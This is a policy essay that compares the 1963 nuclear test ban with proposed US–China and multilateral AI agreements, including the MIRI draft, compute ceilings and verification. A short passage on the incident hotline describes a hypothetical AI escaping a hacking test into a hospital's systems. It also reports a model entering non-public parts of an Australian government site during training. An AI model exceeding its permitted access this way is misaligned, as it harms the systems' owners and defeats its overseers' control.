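Critics say the treaty made a comprehensive ban harder to achieve. Burr and Montford write that it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground testing "a routine event". Kimball and Boese explain that fallout had frightened the public, and once the fallout was gone, the pressure on governments to stop testing altogether disappeared too.

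This argument has considerable merit. The three governments promised in the preamble to keep negotiating for an end to all tests, but serious three-power talks on a comprehensive ban did not resume until 1977. The talks made progress, then broke down around 1980, again partly over verification. The first safeguard also gave the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon a promise they could invoke whenever a president considered ending tests.

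The criticism is weaker as an account of what Kennedy gave up in 1963. Public fear of fallout was at its height between 1958 and 1963, but it did not produce a comprehensive ban because the two sides could not agree on inspections. By July 1963, Khrushchev would not admit a single inspector. Had Kennedy refused the limited ban, the likely alternative was a fourth or fifth year of argument at Geneva while both sides prepared new series of atmospheric tests. The treaty probably did remove pressure that might have helped later, perhaps in the 1970s, when seismologists could tell explosions from earthquakes much better, but it is hard to see how it prevented a comprehensive ban in 1963.

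### The spread of the bomb

Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine, and six of them signed the 1963 treaty, as Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* (2013) notes. The other three are France, China and North Korea.

The treaty explains little of the difference between his forecast and the outcome. Harriman had told Khrushchev that no country could get a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere, but India disproved this with an underground test in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea also began underground. No government is known to have given up its bomb because of the 1963 treaty. Sweden, West Germany and Japan made the decisive promise when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required them to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. American protection also mattered a great deal for West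 Germany and Japan.

The treaty may still have made nuclear testing harder and more expensive. To test a weapon, a state that joined had to dig a shaft and contain the explosion, which is especially hard with a large hydrogen bomb. The treaty also gave the three governments a first agreement to build on, and the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to it. Neither effect is easy to measure.

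Ploughshares also claims that the treaty created an international norm against tests in the air, strong enough that even North Korea, which never joined, tested underground. All six North Korean tests, from 2006 to 2017, were underground, but this alone is weak evidence for the norm because North Korea had other reasons to avoid testing in the air. Debris would have drifted over its neighbours, including China, on which it depends, and foreign laboratories would have learned a lot from the debris about the design of its bombs. The norm may have added to these reasons.

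### The wider treaty of 1996

The Conference on Disarmament spent more than two years negotiating a comprehensive ban. India blocked consensus on the text in 1996, so Australia took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by a large majority. President Bill Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026).

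| | 1963 treaty | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated by | Three governments | The Conference on Disarmament |
| Tests it bans | In the air, in space and under water | All |
| Ratifications needed | The three drafters' | Those of 44 named states |
| Entry into force | 66 days after signing | Not in force after 30 years |
| Ratified or acceded | 125 UN members and Taiwan | 179 states |
| Nuclear-armed states among them | United States, Russia, Britain, India, Israel, Pakistan | Britain, France |
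| Verification | Each state's own means | A worldwide monitoring network, plus inspections once in force |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until it is ratified by 44 particular states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. Nine of them lack a ratification in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179 but did not change the treaty's legal force.

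The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would not have entered into force even if the three powers of 1963 had negotiated the same text and required only their own ratifications, because the United States Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. A rule requiring ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers would also have failed, since China has not ratified the treaty either.

The Senate's two votes suggest that what each treaty banned mattered more. In 1963 Kennedy could win over the Joint Chiefs by promising them underground tests. The resolution that the Senate rejected in 1999 also came with six safeguards, but that treaty banned underground tests, so no president could offer them in return. The weapons laboratories had to rely on computer simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and many senators did not trust these to keep the arsenal reliable.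 Others doubted that anyone could verify the ban.

The list of 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had its own drawback. If the negotiators had instead required, for example, any 65 ratifications, the treaty would have entered into force years ago. It would not have bound the United States, China or India, but the governments that wanted it would have had inspectors. Naming 44 states ensured that the treaty could not bind some potential nuclear powers while leaving others free, but it also gave each of the 44 a veto over its entry into force. In 1963 the three drafters accepted that France and China would stay free to test and brought their treaty into force without them.

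Even so, nuclear testing has nearly stopped since the 1996 treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 test explosions in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before that. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out the tests that followed the treaty. The decline is partly due to the moratoria that the large powers had declared before the treaty was ready, and to the end of the Cold War, which removed much of the reason to test.

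Floyd's organisation has also built much of the verification system that the three powers could not agree on in Geneva. He told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90 percent of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories were ready. Chernenko reports in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) that 32 of the 337 are in Russia, which continued to supply data after 2023. When Floyd spoke, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an on-site inspection of an imaginary test in Namibia. The organisation cannot carry out a real inspection until the comprehensive test ban treaty is in force.

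### Testing in late 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapon tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that testing nuclear weapons is the Department of Energy's job, not the Department of War's. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile launches. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

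On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off a large underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). The device was placed in a big cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a tester muffling the signal, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (2026). Albert Latter had calculated the muffling effect of such a cavity during the Geneva talks. The Turkish paper added that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

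On 24 September, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. Shorouk News' *موسكو تتوعد بإجراءات مضادة مناسبة* (2026) reports that she repeated President Vladimir Putin's position that Russia will respond if the United States or another signatory carries out a full-scale test. Perry World House (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without agreement.

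The 1963 treaty remains in force, but it would allow an American or Russian test deep underground, provided that no debris crossed the testing country's border. The 1996 treaty provides only weak grounds for objection. Iran's delegate argued in November that Trump's remarks breach a signatory's duty not to undermine a treaty before it takes effect, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* (2026). But a state escapes this duty once it makes clear that it will not join, which gives Washington an answer. Trump's first administration announced that it would not seek ratification, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), although Joe Biden's administration reversed that policy on paper.

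## AI agreements that a few states would draft first

In the autumn of 2026, while the nuclear powers argued over testing, the United States and China began regular talks about artificial intelligence, having agreed in September to hold them and to warn each other of accidents. In November, according to the American treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government has published a text. No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Researchers outside government have drafted agreements much stricter than those between the two countries, including some that a few states would start and other states would join later.

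### The September announcements

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House list. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries the Chinese list, which the state news agency Xinhua released. The items on AI match closely, but the two governments use different names for the technology.

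| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Accidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
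| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Trump's new name for AI is "super intelligence". He says the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). His officials use the new name for AI in general, but researchers usually use it for a system far better than people at almost every mental task. Diplomats can talk for years without settling which they mean, but a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would have to define it.

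The two governments had already held one exchange, in September, when they made the announcement. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place during a round of trade talks and that the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first. It was the first under that arrangement, but American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the September exchange and also lead the trade talks. Both can reach their presidents quickly, and their dual role makes it easier for either side to trade a concession on AI safety for one on tariffs or chips.

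The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### A hotline without a threshold

Bessent described the incident channel as a direct way for either country to alert the other to a serious incident. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

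The missing threshold matters because an AI accident can look like an attack. Suppose an American company is testing an AI system's hacking skills when the system escapes the test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to guess whether anyone had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common idea of how to respond.

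Something similar has already happened to an American ally. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during an internal training exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The published terms of the US–China channel don't make clear whether a similar intrusion into a Chinese system would call for a warning.

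Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation could start with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even these.

### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said nine days earlier that the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's published summary mentions neither subject.

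The agreement that Bessent reported from Shenzhen concerned the military use of AI. He told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The second rule is narrower, because it would let an AI system choose targets once a person had started the operation.

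VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention weapons or an agreement. Xi and President Joe Biden had gone a little further on a narrower point in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

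Even a clear promise to keep a human involved could have little effect in practice. Bessent's wording, for example, would be met if an officer had only ten seconds to approve a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations.

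The working-level dialogue was a separate event that had not yet taken place when the presidents met. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the two governments confirmed that they would hold it on 27 November, within the framework of the trade talks. Their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants.

### The UN and China's rival organisation

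Other governments have two larger forums. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is open to every member state and is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

China supports the UN's role and has also proposed a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization at the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the Chinese government suggested basing it there. The proposal stresses poorer countries' access to AI much more than limits on what anyone may build.

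Xi made the same appeal in Shanghai in July 2026. He urged countries to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and offered to help developing nations build their own AI abilities. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He did not name the United States, but the reference was clear. At a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies, he also proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform, which would give poorer states an alternative to expensive Western systems.

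China's foreign ministry also objects to governing AI through small groups. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form exclusive groups or set up ideological barriers, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. But China takes part in a two-member dialogue itself, so it probably objects to groups that the United States leads and China cannot join.

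The American government rejects the larger forums. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. At an APEC meeting chaired by Xi, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI".

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small American non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In November 2025, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher and three colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed agreement would halt progress in general AI until someone knows how to continue safely, which they think could take decades. People could keep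 using existing AI systems.

The main limit applies to training, the process in which a model learns from data. Developers measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft has three bands:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, it is lawful but inspectors monitor it.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may do it.

The ceiling is low by present standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the proposed maximum. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk only if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

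Inspectors cannot count a training run's operations from outside, so the draft also controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Someone with a hidden cluster below that limit could eventually exceed the ceiling on training, but not quickly. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 would pass the ceiling in 28 hours. Actual training is slower because chips seldom run at their peak.

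A ceiling on operations stops limiting how strong models can get if researchers learn to build stronger ones with fewer operations, which they do regularly. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's weakest part because a few people can work out a better training method in an office, whereas a data centre uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide. The drafters propose legal prohibitions and several overlapping kinds of verification, and they concede that new methods could make the agreement less effective.

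The agreement centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, so it could not sensibly begin without both. Each would have to let the other check its data centres. Other states would join by accepting the same limits and the same monitoring. A small state with no large data centres would give up little by joining, and its hospitals and schools could keep their existing AI tools.

The draft is much harsher on states that stay out. Members would not supply them with AI chips outside monitored facilities. If a government or company anywhere came close to building superintelligence, even in a state that had never joined, members could take measures to stop it, with sabotage and military force as the last resort. The researchers argue that a superintelligence built in one country would endanger people in all of them, so a single holdout could defeat the agreement's purpose.

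That follows if one accepts their estimate of the danger. A government that does not accept it would see two great powers claiming the right to bomb its computers under an agreement it had never signed. The threat might persuade small states to join, but carrying it out against a holdout with nuclear weapons, such as Russia, would be very dangerous.

### Clubs with other entry rules

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a milder system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would found an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting them. The founders would not need to include both the United States and China.

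Trade restrictions would put pressure on other states to join. Certified states would refuse imports whose production involved AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop sending that country chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose Ardenia exports furniture and its factories plan their work with an AI service from an uncertified neighbour. The furniture could not enter certified markets until the factories changed supplier or the neighbour met the standards. Each new member would enlarge the certified market and give the remaining outsiders more reason to join.

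The proposal to certify governments borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee airlines. An aircraft from a badly supervised country is easy to recognise when it lands, but customs officers cannot tell by inspecting an imported table whose software planned its manufacture. They would depend on companies' declarations, which a certified government would have to audit.

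One AI treaty already has a rule for admitting new states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. Its members drafted it with the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, which signed on the first day. China took no part. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. After that, a state that did not help draft it can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

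The convention obliges parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It does not limit how powerful a system can be, and parties need not apply it to their national security work. It is therefore little evidence of whether governments would accept similar entry rules in a treaty that stopped them from building something.

| Proposal or treaty | Who starts it | How others join | What outsiders face |
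|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Accept the same limits and monitoring | No chips outside monitored sites, and possibly force |
| Certification plan | Any group of willing states | Meet the standards and obtain a certificate | Closed markets and possibly no chips |
| Council of Europe convention | Five states, three of them Council members | By invitation, if they did not help draft it | Nothing |

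### Talking without signing

Trump's government is willing to discuss AI with China but has shown no interest in a treaty. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statements are not wholly consistent. On the day he denounced "globalist regulation" at APEC, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant rules that each country makes for itself.

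There is a reasonable case for stopping at talks. A warning channel needs little trust, because neither side has to admit inspectors or give anything up. It can begin at once, while a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the American Senate. A treaty's technical limits might also be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Bessent told his New York audience on 10 November to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide.

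The Shenzhen understanding has no published text, and the only detailed account of it comes from one side and contains two versions of the rule. If an American or Chinese weapon later acted on its own, the other government would have no agreed wording to cite.

### The argument for a lead first

Bessent's main argument against limits is that the United States is safer if it stays ahead. In June he said the country's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he argued that a lead protects people because attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models to break into computers, and the best defence is a stronger model. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes him calling the American laboratories "our shield against SI".

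The US government restricts China's access to chips to keep its lead. The H200, from Nvidia's second tier, is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get, and only under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by limiting Chinese companies' access to chips they rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind.

The argument for staying ahead is strongest against foreign hackers. A company with the best model can find the weak points in its own country's software before an attacker with a weaker model does. A lead does not help with accidents caused by the leader's own systems, such as the intrusion in Australia, and racing to keep it leaves less time to prevent them. The argument also leaves open what the United States should do with its lead. If China is many years behind, American companies could slow down for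 a year or two and still be first. If China is close behind, the lead offers little protection.

China has reasons to be wary of a treaty like MIRI's, though a freeze might suit a country with worse chips because it would stop the leader too. China would have to open its data centres to American checks. It would also have to stop offering the open-source models on which it has built its appeal to poorer countries, because anyone with enough chips can copy a published model and train it further. It might also suspect that a ban on large training runs would preserve any advantage American companies already had.

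A few politicians want much more than either government does. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress in late November to pause advanced AI development and "ban artificial superintelligence". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who doubted that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Ansari asked for an American law rather than a treaty. The MIRI researchers want a treaty, but they wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not yet exist.

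## Where the 1963 sequence fits AI and where it does not

The MIRI draft begins with the United States and China and brings in other states later, as the three powers did in 1963. In an appendix, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical path to this, which they do not present as a recommendation. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration and exchange some information. Later they would warn each other before large training runs, then test limits and ways of checking them, and finally use the results to make an agreement for all states.

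Anyone who cites the 1963 treaty as a reason to draft first and invite later relies on five premises:

1. A few states hold nearly all of the capability.
2. Those states can ban what they can already check from outside.
3. Other states lose little by joining.
4. A state that stays out cannot undo the agreement.
5. Governments control the activity they promise to stop.

All five were true or nearly true of nuclear testing in 1963. Only the first is about as true of AI in 2026, though the leaders have a much smaller lead.

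### How writers on AI use the test ban

Writers on AI agreements seldom start from the 1963 test ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons in five security arrangements, none of them a test ban. Scher and colleagues do cite a test ban, the 1974 treaty, because its 150-kiloton limit is a precedent for putting a numerical cap on a technology.

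Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) makes the most direct use of the 1963 talks. Daley recalls that early that year Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Daley thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the episode as a warning, but he does not propose copying the treaty.

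An essay in Foreign Affairs, which Minval Politika (2026) summarised in Russian, objects to nuclear comparisons in general, arguing that they make nuclear arms control look more successful than it has been and hide how much harder AI will be to govern.

### A few states and a short lead

Four states had tested nuclear devices by July 1963, and three of them negotiated the treaty. Frontier AI is at least as concentrated. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on six leading models, three American and three Chinese, and got 2,708. They estimated that all the top AI companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff. The head of Amazon's research laboratory for general AI told an interviewer that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to build a frontier model. The American and Chinese governments could therefore cover nearly all of the work.

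AI differs from nuclear weapons in how quickly others catch up. The United States exploded its first bomb four years before the Soviet Union and more than fourteen years before France. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, is probably not much longer, though this is an inference. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably reach their level within a couple of years.

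A short lead may make an agreement easier to reach. Daley argues that rivals are most likely to accept some monitoring when neither can be sure of keeping a lead. If a lead could turn into a lasting monopoly, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. He adds that some nuclear agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and that an AI race may offer nothing comparable.

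The 1963 record supports him. Khrushchev thought both sides had tested enough, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing says that it has trained enough models.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues write that a site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large footprint and its own electrical substation, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city. They suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that none has been turned into a data centre.

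Finding a data centre proves less than finding fallout. In the early 1960s, a government that collected fresh fission products had proof that someone had set off a nuclear explosion, whereas spotting a data centre shows only that someone owns a lot of chips. The chips may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and the two look the same from above. In this respect a data centre is like the tremors of 1958, which might have been earthquakes or bombs.

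Small sites are also a problem. A site with 1,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and it would be easy to miss. The draft relies on inspectors because national means of detection could not enforce the ceiling.

One can roughly estimate, from figures that Scher and colleagues give, how high a ceiling would have to be for governments to do without inspectors. Suppose satellites find every site with more than 10,000 H100s and miss all the smaller ones. A hidden site just under that size would need almost four months at full speed, or about eight at half speed, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A ceiling of about 10^26 FLOP would therefore at least make secret violations slow. It would be a hundred times higher than the MIRI ceiling and about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. Scher and colleagues do not propose this, and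 the calculation ignores the possibility of linking several hidden sites.

Such a ceiling would be the closest AI equivalent of the three-environment ban, and it would have the same weakness. The superpowers moved their tests underground after 1963, and developers under a ceiling of 10^26 would try to get more out of smaller runs, which they already do well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a lawful run of 10^26 would match a run of 9 × 10^26 today.

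A lower ceiling on training runs requires access that exposes secrets. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. AI companies and cloud providers keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a joint office compares them with lists of chips. More detailed records make cheating easier to catch, but they also reveal more to a rival about how the other side trains its models. Less detailed records leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more records. Better AI tools help both the office find violations and spies learn from the same data. Daley concludes that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

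Khrushchev offered sealed "black boxes" in place of inspectors, and engineers hope that chips can one day do a similar job by proving how their owners have used them without revealing the details. Scher and colleagues do not think this technology is ready, so their draft starts with inspectors with physical access. It also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year on each member's territory, the number that the United States and Britain wanted on Soviet territory in July 1960. But Washington and Beijing must both agree to each of these inspections, so either could block a visit to its own sites. The three powers quarrelled over the same kind of veto at Geneva.

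The alternative is to ban something nearly invisible and trust the members. Governments did this in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union broke it with a weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it. The convention is probably a better guide than the 1963 treaty to how a ban on AI research would work without inspections.

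### What other states would give up

Most governments that joined in 1963 had no nuclear programme and gave up nothing. By contrast, almost every government wants to use AI, and many want companies that build it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that any great power will need its own cutting-edge AI.

How much a state would lose depends on the ceiling. Suppose a university in Ardenia wants to train a model in the national language, using 10^23 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not affect it. Under the MIRI draft, Ardenia would have to report the run in advance, show inspectors all the code and data, and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. If the university owned more than 16 H100s (about $500,000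 worth in 2025), it would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The 1963 treaty required nothing like this of states without a bomb, so it did not need to reward them for joining, but a strict AI agreement probably would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison because its members without nuclear weapons admit inspectors to civilian industry and expect something in return. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with nuclear power and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry, and they suggest sharing safe uses of AI in the same way. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure and security benefits as incentives, with sanctions for governments that still hesitate.

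### A holdout with something to publish

France and China kept testing in the atmosphere after 1963, but the treaty still delivered most of its benefits. Fallout adds up, so every test that a member gave up meant less fallout in the air, whatever the holdouts did. French and Chinese tests also did not give any other country a bomb.

A holdout in AI could do more damage because people can copy, transfer and adapt a model, as the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg (2026) reports from the Foreign Affairs essay. If one state outside the agreement let a company publish a very capable model, people everywhere could run it, including in the states that had promised not to build one. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, two open-weight models are already above the MIRI ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and no agreement can recall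 the copies of either model.

How much it matters that some states stay outside an agreement depends on what the drafters want to prevent. If the United States and China only want to warn each other of accidents, a third country's model does little harm to their agreement. If they want to prevent superintelligence altogether, a single failure could defeat that goal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts four states that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or left it, and built nuclear weapons. Most governments consider that treaty a success. Scher and colleagues would not accept the same result for superintelligence, because they think even one superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

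On the other hand, the AI drafters would have more power over holdouts than the drafters of 1963 had. France and China could make bombs without anything from Washington, London or Moscow. A state that wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, and Taiwan makes most of them. An article in the magazine Persuasion that argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence suggests that members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. These measures could delay a new model but would not affect one that people had already downloaded.

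The drafters might also suspect each other of using a holdout. The Soviet government saw France's first nuclear test in 1960 as a gain for the West, according to a history published by the Hoover Institution. China could take the same view of a European company that kept training large models while American companies had to stop, especially if Americans had invested in it.

### Companies instead of weapons laboratories

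In 1963 only governments could test nuclear weapons, so a government could keep the treaty with little more than an order to its own officials. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and they have strong commercial reasons to move faster than governments can regulate them. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the two superpowers and one among a handful of companies. A treaty would have to stop the race among the companies to stop the one between the superpowers.

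Governments could do this by law, as in Daley's imaginary agreement, where national laws bind the companies, the cloud providers and the owners of large clusters. The 1963 phrase "jurisdiction or control" would need refining, though. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and their draft makes each state responsible for its own part.

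Companies could also influence the terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the 1963 treaty in exchange for a large programme of underground tests, even though they reported to the president. AI companies, which do not report to him, would probably also demand concessions for supporting an agreement. The obvious one is freedom to keep looking for better training methods, which would let AI progress continue much as underground testing let weapons development continue. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for lifting the limits, whether or not the danger has passed.

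Dodge and Hochberg also argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Soviet cheating on arms control. But after 1963 the Soviet Union did stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which others could easily have detected. Whether China would keep an AI agreement probably depends more on how easily others could detect a violation than on how its courts work.

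### The 1963 clauses rewritten for two powers

Suppose the United States and China copy the 1963 treaty as closely as they can, with no inspectors and the ceiling they could roughly enforce by satellite.

| Clause | 1963 treaty | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No nuclear explosions in the air, in space or under water | No training run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Entry into force | The three drafters ratify | Both drafters ratify |
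| Amendment | A majority of the parties, including all three drafters | A majority of the parties, including both drafters |
| Depositaries | Washington, London and Moscow | Washington and Beijing |
| Exit | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The rule on entry into force is the easiest part to apply to AI. A treaty would bind the two governments that host most frontier developers once both ratified it, and no other state could hold it up. Daley warns that a real agreement would also depend on the states that host chips and cloud services, so the two would need other states to join soon afterwards.

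The 1963 depositary clause would fail for an AI treaty. In 1963 at least one of the three depositaries recognised each disputed government. Today neither Washington nor Beijing recognises Taiwan, so Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, would have nowhere to deposit its papers. Adding a third depositary that recognised Taiwan would not help, because Beijing would refuse to share the role with it. Scher and colleagues offer a way round this, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could do something similar for AI if Beijing was willing to ignore the form of the arrangement and accept the result.

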